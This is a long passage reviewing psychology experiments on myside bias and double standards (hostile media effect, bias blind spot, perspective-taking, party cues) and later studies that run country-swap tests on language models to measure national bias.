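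The last row of the table is the best evidence for a failure of perspective-taking, because students had to imagine how the programmes would look to someone without a side. The two sides' estimates were 31 points apart, so at least one was wrong. Wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation, because each side expected neutral viewers to turn against its own cause. The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli group, but Vallone and colleagues warn against treating these answers as the truth, since Americans who call themselves neutral may lean towards Israel. Neutral students who knew as much about the conflict as the partisans gave ratings about midway between those of the two sides.

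Ignorance of the other side's case doesn't seem to cause the bias either. In both partisan groups, students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more bias against their side (correlations of 0.31 and 0.41). They may have noticed more of what the programmes left out. They were also more emotionally involved, so the effects of knowledge and feeling are hard to separate.

Partisans do not always see the news as biased against their side. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, Vallone and colleagues telephoned 160 voters, and 66 per cent said the media had been fair. Of those who saw bias, 89 per cent thought it was against their own candidate. When the researchers later showed articles about the campaign to supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, they found no general tendency to see hostile bias, apparently because few participants still cared strongly about the election.

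### Seeing bias in other people

People recognise myside bias more easily in others than in themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross described eight biases in neutral language to 24 Stanford students, including reactive devaluation, harsher scrutiny of unwelcome evidence and the belief that the media are hostile to one's side. The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each bias on a scale from 1 to 9. Their mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

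Stanford students may well reason better than the average American, so the researchers asked another class of 30 to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank to 5.05 against 5.85, and it was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. The students did not rate themselves above their classmates on procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task will take, as they would have if vanity alone explained their ratings. People notice these failings, at least afterwards, but a biased judgement feels accurate to the person making it.

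In a follow-up, Pronin and colleagues found that people who had rated themselves better than average insisted their ratings were accurate, even after reading how the bias could have affected them. They also gave people a test on which each person and a peer succeeded or failed, and then asked how valid the test was. Participants thought their peer's answer was self-serving but their own was objective, although both answers followed the same pattern.

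The bias blind spot explains why a gap between verdicts might persist after people are asked to be fair, though it does not cause the gap. People who already think they are being fair see nothing to correct.

### Considering the opposite

Telling people to be fair may do little to reduce bias, while giving them something specific to check may do more. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The second instruction amounts to doing a swap test mentally.

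Asking participants to consider the opposite reduced the bias more than asking them to be fair. The same was true in a parallel experiment on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice also reduced the bias. A desire to please the researchers is an unlikely explanation, because participants with only that motive should have responded at least as well to a direct request for fairness. According to the article's library record, the two experiments by Lord and colleagues had about 150 participants in total, a small number by current standards.

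The result fits the perspective-taking account but doesn't establish it. The instruction could also give a student who wants the death penalty to deter murder, and judges studies accordingly, a way to catch herself. Or she might read it as telling her not to let her prior belief affect her rating of the study, as she otherwise would have. A remedy can therefore work by bringing the other side to mind, by weakening a motive or by changing the standard people think they should apply.

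### A warm-up in scientific reasoning

Drummond and Fischhoff (2019), in *Does "putting on your thinking cap" reduce myside bias*, tested whether people become fairer if they use their reasoning skills just before judging evidence. They recruited roughly equal numbers of supporters and opponents of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law. Each participant read a short news article about one study of a rule that let young adults stay on their parents' insurance until age 26. One version reported that the rule had increased young people's access to health care, and the other reported that it had not. Both studies were real and used the same method, and the articles were otherwise identical.

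Participants rated the evidence on a seven-point scale. Some took a scientific reasoning test of 11 short problems before rating the evidence, and others took it afterwards. The second experiment added a group that took a numeracy test first. The third added a group that took the reasoning test and was then told to apply their "scientific thinking skills" to the study. The table shows how much higher people rated the study when it suited their view of the law.

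| Before reading the article | Experiment 1 (605 people) | Experiment 2 (870) | Experiment 3 (824) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Reasoning test | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Numeracy test | | 0.50 | |
| Reasoning test and instruction | | | 0.39 |

Neither test alone reliably reduced the bias. With the instruction added, the gap was less than half as large as in the group that took no test, a difference that would arise by chance alone about three times in a hundred. Drummond and Fischhoff conclude that people need a clear signal to use the skills they have. This matches Stanovich and West's view that people set their opinions aside mainly when they are instructed to.

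But the experiment provides little evidence that the instruction itself reduced the gap. The gap was 0.49 with the reasoning test alone, only 0.10 more than with the test and the instruction, and the margin of error on that difference is about 0.4. The group without a test also had an unusually large gap, more than four times the one in the first experiment, so part of the improvement may be due to chance.

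The instruction may also have changed what participants thought they were being asked. One of the six statements they rated was that the study reflected the law's true impact on young adults. Someone who knows other research on the law should take it into account when rating that statement. But before the ratings, the instructed group read a reminder to judge the quality of "this one study", and so to ignore what else they knew. If the gap shrank for this reason, some of the original gap was a sensible use of prior beliefs.

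Participants also chose the best criticism of the study from a list of three. Those who had taken the reasoning test did better, with 81 per cent choosing correctly in the second experiment against 73 per cent of those who had not. People found the flaw about equally often whether or not the study suited them. They could evidently recognise a weakness in welcome evidence when asked, yet they still rated such evidence more highly. Without being asked, they may not look for the weakness, or they may find it and give it less weight. In the third experiment, those who scored higher on the reasoning test showed more bias, although the first experiment had found no such relationship.

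### When imagining the other side backfires

Asking people to imagine an opponent's point of view brings a person to mind as well as the arguments, and the results vary more than when people are told to consider the opposite while judging a piece of evidence. Tuller and colleagues reported in 2015 that taking an opponent's perspective softened people's attitudes. In *The power of being heard*, Bruneau and Saxe (2012) arranged short exchanges between Mexican immigrants and White Americans, and between Israelis and Palestinians. One person described the difficulties of life in their society and the other had to summarise the account accurately. White Americans and Israelis thought better of the other group mainly after listening, while Mexican immigrants and Palestinians did so mainly after someone from the other group had listened to them. This suggests that not everyone's problem is a failure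 to consider the other side, since the weaker party in a conflict may already know the stronger party's view well.

In other experiments, perspective-taking made people act more selfishly. Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006), in *When perspective taking increases taking*, asked people to divide a scarce resource. Half wrote down how much it would be fair for them to take, while the other half first thought about what would be fair for the other parties, according to the Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking*. Those who considered the others said that it was fair to take less for themselves, as the perspective-taking account predicts, but then took more.

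The likely reason is that people who imagine a rival's thoughts also imagine the rival's greed. Suppose Norway and Iceland are dividing a cod quota. A Norwegian negotiator who considers Iceland's position will see that it has a fair claim to half. He will also imagine the Icelanders planning to take 60 per cent, and may claim 60 per cent himself before they do. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) argue in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups* that such cynical expectations are most likely in competitive settings. Perspective-taking is therefore riskiest between rivals, where people most often recommend it.

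Thinking about what others contributed can also make a real imbalance more obvious. In a companion article, Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) point out that people who believe they have done more than their share may feel more unfairly treated after thinking about what others did. Whether the exercise calms a dispute depends on how people see the other side's contribution.

Rhia Catapano, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker studied self-persuasion, in which people become more open to a view they oppose by coming up with arguments for it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open to Their Beliefs*, adding perspective-taking to this exercise can make it less effective. Waikar (2019), in *Why Putting Yourself in Their Shoes Might Backfire*, explains that this happens when the person's values differ from the opponent's. A supporter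 of strict gun laws who has to argue against them might say that police enforce such laws unevenly, a reason that matters to her. If she first imagines a typical opponent, she is more likely to write about self-reliance or distrust of government, arguments that represent the other side accurately but don't persuade her.

A person who imagines an opponent's view may also guess wrong. In *Be Mindwise*, an extract from a book for general readers, Epley warns that encouraging countries in conflict to take each other's perspective can push them further apart. He contrasts perspective-taking with "perspective-getting", which means finding out what the other person thinks, for instance by asking. Being told to imagine the other side adds no information about it, so if someone's picture of that side is already a caricature, thinking about it longer will not correct it.

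These experiments support the perspective-taking account only in part. Epley and colleagues' participants judged fairness less selfishly after thinking about others, so some of the original imbalance came from not considering them. But people's verdicts on a policy may depend on what they expect the other side to do as well as on what they think it deserves.

### Reminding people of their own country's record

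Governments often answer criticism by saying that the critic has done the same, which commentators call whataboutism. This can change the subject, but it also shows the audience the matching case that a between-subjects test leaves out. In 2021, political scientists tested its effect on 2,452 American adults.

Participants read two invented news stories, set in 2027, about the government of Russia, Turkey or Germany. In one, it secretly funded a candidate in a French presidential election. In the other, it held refugees in violent, overcrowded camps. The United States condemned this conduct and threatened punishment. The accused government then refused to comment, denied the charge or pointed to something the United States had done. Participants who read this last reply also read that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the American conduct. The table shows how much each reply changed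 the share of Americans who approved of the US response or supported sanctions, compared with no comment.

| Reply from the accused government | Approval of US criticism | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| The US has recently done the same | −18 points | −10 points |
| The US did something similar decades ago | −13 points | −9 points |
| The US has tortured terrorism suspects | −7 points | no clear change |

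It made little difference which country the US had accused. Replies from Russia lowered approval of the US criticism by 21 points, and replies from Germany lowered it by 22. In the experiments on peace plans, by contrast, people rated a proposal lower because the other side had made it. Readers have to guess how a vague peace plan will work out, and knowing who wrote it helps them guess, whereas a fact that independent checkers have confirmed is true no matter who points it out.

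Many participants who read about recent American conduct called the criticism hypocritical when they explained their answers. The researchers estimated that about 32 per cent of the fall in approval came from doubt that the government was sincere, and about 5 per cent from a belief that the two countries were morally equivalent. Such estimates rest on strong assumptions about causation, but they suggest that participants' opinion of their own government fell more than their opinion of the other rose.

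People can hold both countries to one standard without reacting this way. Someone who thinks secretly funding a foreign candidate is wrong could condemn both Russia and the United States and still want sanctions. The reminder of torture also lowered approval, which is harder to explain by a common standard because torture has no bearing on whether interfering in a French election deserves criticism. The reminder may have reduced participants' trust in the government generally.

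The reply probably contained information that was new to many Americans, such as the claim that their government had intervened in at least 23 foreign elections since 2000. The experiment therefore can't show whether people changed their verdict because they considered how American criticism looks from abroad or because they had new information. A closer test would have them judge the same conduct by the United States, with Russia as the critic, and compare the two verdicts.

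In January 2022 the researchers repeated the experiment with 3,200 people and added replies from the US government. In the refugee story, admitting fault and saying the government had already taken steps to improve conditions recovered 11 points of approval, and citing America's record of accepting refugees recovered 8. In the election story, an admission, a dismissal and a claim to have been promoting democracy each made no significant difference.

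### Information, effort and warnings about parties

In *Party Over Policy*, Cohen reports that his students followed their party's position on welfare even when conditions encouraged effortful thought. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* also found that pushing people to think harder did not measurably weaken the influence of party labels, but giving them facts about a policy did.

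Information can reduce the bias, as in a tax experiment described on the London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2019). Researchers asked Americans to choose between a sales tax and an income tax. Democrats followed their party's apparent position, whichever tax it favored, until they learned that a sales tax falls more heavily on poorer people. Party labels also mattered less for a policy whose ideological direction was already obvious. People who don't know who will pay can only follow their party, and finding out lets them apply values they already had.

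This favours the view that party labels substitute for knowledge, but a motive could produce the same result. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), the researchers who compared facts with effort caution that some voters may use policy details to make an informed choice while others use them to work out which position suits their social group. A Democrat who learns that a tax hurts the poor may oppose it because she cares about the poor, or because she now knows what other Democrats would say. The effect also varied in strength by issue.

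Ferrari (2026), in *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?*, tested whether warning people about partisan bias reduces it. He surveyed 798 Americans about eight policies, four familiar, such as a higher minimum wage, and four obscure, such as electronic filing for government agencies. For some policies, he told participants that one party in Congress supported the policy and the other opposed it, choosing at random which party was which. In half of the design, he also warned them that each party sometimes supports policies its own voters would reject if they thought carefully.

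Without the warning, a label describing Republicans as in favour and Democrats as opposed lowered Democrats' support by about 20 points and raised Republicans' by about 30. Ferrari estimates that the warning reduced the first effect by 6 points and the second by about 14. When the label had Democrats in favour, the warning made no detectable difference to either party's voters.

Only one of these four comparisons is statistically significant at the usual level, the one for Republicans who read that their own party was in favour. If the warning had no effect, four independent comparisons would still produce at least one significant result about 19 per cent of the time. Support among Democrats could not rise much when they read that their own party was in favour, since 85 per cent already supported the policies without any label, but that doesn't explain why the warning failed among Republicans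 who read that Democrats were in favour.

Ferrari also checked whether the warning had registered, and found that people who read it were less confident that a party's endorsement reveals what a policy contains. Many still followed their party. Some presumably wanted to support their side whatever the policy contained. Others may have reasoned that an imperfect guide was better than none, especially for a policy on electronic filing. These different possible motives make the warning's partial failure hard to interpret.

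In *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, Robison found in three survey experiments that a more specific warning reduced the influence of party labels. He gave people information implying that their party's position resulted from lobbying by interest groups and campaign donors. This makes the label weaker evidence, because a voter who relies on her party to have studied the policy should trust it less if a donor wrote the position. The warning might also make a loyal supporter feel less loyal, so these experiments don't separate the label's value as evidence from loyalty either.

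### Testing a remedy and its cause together

Suppose a pollster tells Norwegians that Norway's fishing closure would cost 900 Icelandic fishermen their income, and approval of the closure falls. Respondents may not have thought of the Icelanders until then, or may have supposed there were only 50. They may have felt sorry for them, or taken the sentence as a hint that the pollster wanted a fair answer. A more informative experiment would need to distinguish between these explanations.

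Researchers could first ask people to list everyone the closure would affect. If most Norwegians mention Icelandic crews unprompted and still prefer their own country's closure, forgetting the other side is not the main cause. Researchers could then give one group the number 900 without asking them to imagine anyone, and ask another group to imagine the people affected without giving them the number. Telling people the standard, for example that they should judge only whether the cod survey justifies a closure, would show how much of the gap came from different readings of the question. People who still approve more of Norway's closure after considering the Icelanders, learning the numbers and understanding the standard probably have a motive or a value that favours Norway.

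As with the extra conditions for the car experiment, the difficulty is recruiting enough people. If a prompt halved a 20-point gap, researchers with 200 participants per version would detect the effect only about three times in ten, because the margin of error on the 10-point change is about 13 points. To detect it eight times in ten, they would need about 730 people per version, or 2,900 in total. Drummond and Fischhoff had about 140 people per version in their second and third experiments, so they could have missed a moderate effect of their reasoning test on the bias.

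## The same test given to language models

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. ChatGPT and its competitors run on such models, and many people use them to summarise news or assess an argument. Since 2025, researchers have been giving language models swap tests about countries.

Unlike a person, a model can judge both versions of a policy without its first answer influencing its second, because it has no memory of the first version if researchers present the second in a new conversation. Researchers can therefore compare two independent verdicts from the same judge. They also don't need to recruit participants, and a model can judge every combination of countries in a few hours.

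### A statement and its supposed author

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested two American models (OpenAI's o3-mini and xAI's Grok 2), a Chinese model (DeepSeek Reasoner) and a French model from Mistral. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates and the war in Ukraine. All four models then rated their agreement with each of the 4,800 statements, from 0 to 1, under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author, and the others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from China, the United States or France, or to a language model.

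When no author was named, average agreement was above 90 per cent for every pairing of rater and writer. The researchers had asked for "the right position to hold" on each topic, and the models mostly wrote moderate statements that few readers would reject. The main exception was Taiwan's sovereignty, where DeepSeek's average agreement with Grok's statements was only 56 per cent.

Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models, most in DeepSeek, where it fell by 6.2 percentage points. Agreement was higher when the supposed author was American or French. The table shows how agreement with statements about Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza changed compared with the ratings when no author was named.

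| Model | Developer's country | Change for "a person from China" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | China | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | United States | −14.2 points |
| Mistral | France | −4.5 points (not significant) |
| o3-mini | United States | −2.6 points |

The author's supposed nationality made no visible difference on environmental topics. On Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with supposed Chinese authors and slightly less with American ones. The ratings started so close to the top of the scale that naming an author could lower them much more than raise them.

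The models' explanations suggest why the ratings fell. DeepSeek rated one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85 per cent when the author was described as "a person" and at 0 when the author was described as Chinese, on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of universal public health care at 95 per cent, but at 0 when the author was described as American, on the grounds that the proposal did not match the American system.

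This is different from reactive devaluation. Israelis who gave a low rating to a Palestinian plan may have suspected that it served Palestinian interests, but these ratings fell when the supposed author disagreed with his own government or its policies. If his nationality is evidence of anything, it should count in his favour, since he has less reason than most to make that argument insincerely. DeepSeek and Grok seem to have rated how well the statement fitted its author instead of whether they agreed with it. Germani and Spitale also doubt that hostility to Chinese people explains the result. Telling the models to ignore the author would test whether they had misread the question.

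*AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, advises users to ask a model the same question with and without the source, which is a small swap test they can run themselves.

### The same attack by either country

For *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) used legal questions, where a country's name should matter less than in matters of opinion. They wrote 61 scenarios with the help of researchers in international law. In one, set in a town called Eastville in 2028, Russian forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill a single suspected militant, and 106 Ukrainian civilians die. The matching version keeps the same setting but swaps the two countries. The models had to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, defend the attacker or argue the victim's case.

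Seven models each answered 800 such pairs, 5,600 in total. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then compared the two answers in each pair. It rated how unequal they were, from 0 to 3 on each of five points, for a possible total of 15. The five points were loaded wording, how serious the act appeared, the depth of the arguments, the legal standards applied and the assignment of responsibility. Most pairs involved countries in conflict or tension. The control pairs involved invented countries or real ones without a recent conflict, such as Sweden and Norway.

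| Model | Developer's country | Conflict or tension | Controls | Gap | Disputed the facts for one country only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | US | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | US | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 | 1.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | US | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 | 1.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | France | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 | 0.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | China | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | China | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 14.2% |
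| Qwen3.5-122B | China | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 | 22.3% |

All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than they treated the controls, and none of the gaps is likely to be due to chance. Wording changed the most on average, followed by responsibility and severity.

Much of each score does not come from the countries, however. When Abboud and colleagues reworded only the opening line of a prompt, the two answers to a conflict scenario differed by 2.54 points on average. Swapping the countries added another 1.24 points. Experiments on people rarely have a baseline like this, because people remember their first answers.

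The last column of the table shows how often a model disputed the facts of one version but not the other. In one pair, Qwen3.5-397B accepted that Saudi Arabia had bombed Yemenis. When Yemen was the attacker, it objected that Yemeni forces have no such bombs, then reached the same legal conclusion. Disputing the facts of only one version is the models' equivalent of a difference in prior belief. To test its effect, the researchers told the models to assume that every stated fact was accurate. The score of Qwen3.5-122B fell by 1.08 points, about half its gap, and the scores of Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax fell by less. The scores of the other four models hardly changed, as expected, since they had seldom disputed the facts.

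A swap can make a text implausible in other ways too. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) asked four models to choose between two countries' accounts of the same historical event. GPT-4o-mini chose the American account over the Chinese one 81 per cent of the time when neither had a label. When the researchers put each country's name on the other's account, the model rejected both 43 per cent of the time. Rejecting both may be right, since a Chinese defence of China's conduct is a poor statement of the American position.

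Abboud and colleagues also recorded which country came off better. Across all seven models, Ukraine did better than Russia in 176 pairs and worse in 28, and the United States did better than China in 154 and worse in 48. But Claude, the model that compared the answers, could have a bias of its own. In a smaller sample, the United States came off better in 79 per cent of the pairs with a clear winner when Claude could see the countries' names and in 54 per cent when the researchers hid them, so most of the American advantage may come from Claude. Ukraine's figure fell much less, from 82 to 72 per cent. The overall gaps are more reliable, since hiding the names barely changed the scores and a second judge from another company ranked the models in almost the same order.

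### Do models favour their developers' country?

The models from the three Chinese companies had the largest gaps in *Poli-Bias*, and Alibaba's two Qwen models were especially uneven in scenarios involving China. But a gap can be large whichever country benefits, and the pooled results are not enough to tell whether Chinese models favour China.

Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, compared the five permanent members of the UN Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3-70B, Mistral-Small and Qwen3-30B, using 722 records of the Council's resolutions and votes. The standard of comparison is each country's actual voting record, not the same text with another country's name in it, so this is not a strict swap test.

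One test asked models to vote on 66 failed resolutions as the representative of each country. All four models portrayed France, Britain and the United States as more supportive of the resolutions than they had been. GPT-4o-mini portrayed China and Russia as much more hostile than they had been, but the other three models portrayed China as slightly more supportive. Another test asked which country had probably vetoed a resolution that had actually passed. Mistral-Small named Russia about 584 times out of roughly 650, while GPT-4o-mini named the United States most often, about 394 times.

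Choi and colleagues conclude that the models are biased against China and Russia and towards the three Western members. The veto test is weak evidence for this because the question required a guess, and Russia has often used its veto. Since nobody had vetoed these resolutions, the researchers counted every answer as bias against the country named. Two other tests compared the models' rankings of the five countries with a ranking the researchers calculated from votes on the failed resolutions. The calculated ranking puts China first on human rights, ahead of France and Britain, so a model that ranks China lower counts as biased against it. Someone who judged countries by how they treat their own citizens would choose a different standard.

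These problems matter less for comparisons between models, because all four used the same standard. Qwen ranked China below the standard on six of seven topics, much like the others. Mistral-Small, the French model, ranked France below it on six of seven topics and was the harshest of the four on France. Neither result suggests that the model favors its developer's country.

The closest test of home favouritism compares language models before and after post-training, the last stage of their training. A company first trains a model to continue ordinary text, then uses post-training to make it answer questions the way the company wants. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared the two stages in seven families of models. They asked the models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in scenarios such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, with each country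 in both roles.

Post-training moved the answers towards the developer's side in six of the seven families. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. But seven is a small sample. If each shift were equally likely to go either way, six or more would go the developer's way 8 times in 128, and the usual two-sided test doubles this to a probability of 0.125. Collecting thousands of answers from one model doesn't enlarge the sample, because each company's model is only one case.

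Only Qwen 2.5 clearly favored China after post-training. Its odds of choosing China rose from close to even to about 18 to 1. It also rated Zhaodong, an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, above Bretherland, another invented country. But when it had to write a sentence or two of reasoning first, its choices split almost evenly.

Other results are also mixed. *Do language models favor their home countries?* found that DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than three Western models did, but rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, above him. In the study of historical events, the Russian model GigaChat-Max preferred the American account to the Soviet one 64 per cent of the time. So some models favour their developers' country on some tests, but this is not a general rule. Most of the models in these studies are small or outdated, so the results may not hold for today's strongest models.

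### Why a model's gap is not evidence of human motives

Kahan's explanation of partisan reasoning depends on social consequences, such as friends thinking less of someone for defending Russia. It cannot apply to a language model, which has no friends and no job that a foreign car could threaten. When a model's verdict changes with the country, the cause must lie in the text it learned from, its later training or the wording of the question.

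The experiments show that a double standard can appear in a judge with no national loyalty, but they don't settle whether human gaps come from prior belief or from motive. Very different processes can give the same answers, so how a model reaches a verdict on a bombing doesn't tell us how a person does. People with strong loyalties also wrote much of the text that models are trained on. If American newspapers excuse American actions because their writers are patriotic, a model trained on those newspapers may excuse the same actions without any patriotism. Its gap would then come indirectly from human motives, and a swap test on the model could not distinguish it from a gap that came from accurate reporting.

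Germani and Spitale argue that human biases are rooted in group identity, whereas a model's are "procedural" and reflect assumptions in its training data. That is plausible for the models, but their study did not test any people on the same statements. Some of the gaps in people's verdicts also come from beliefs about a country's past conduct rather than from identity.

A model's side is also much easier to change than a person's. In the study of historical events, the four models chose the Chinese account over the American one 14 to 24 per cent of the time. When Salnikov and colleagues instructed them to answer as a Chinese patriot, the models chose it 93 to 100 per cent of the time.
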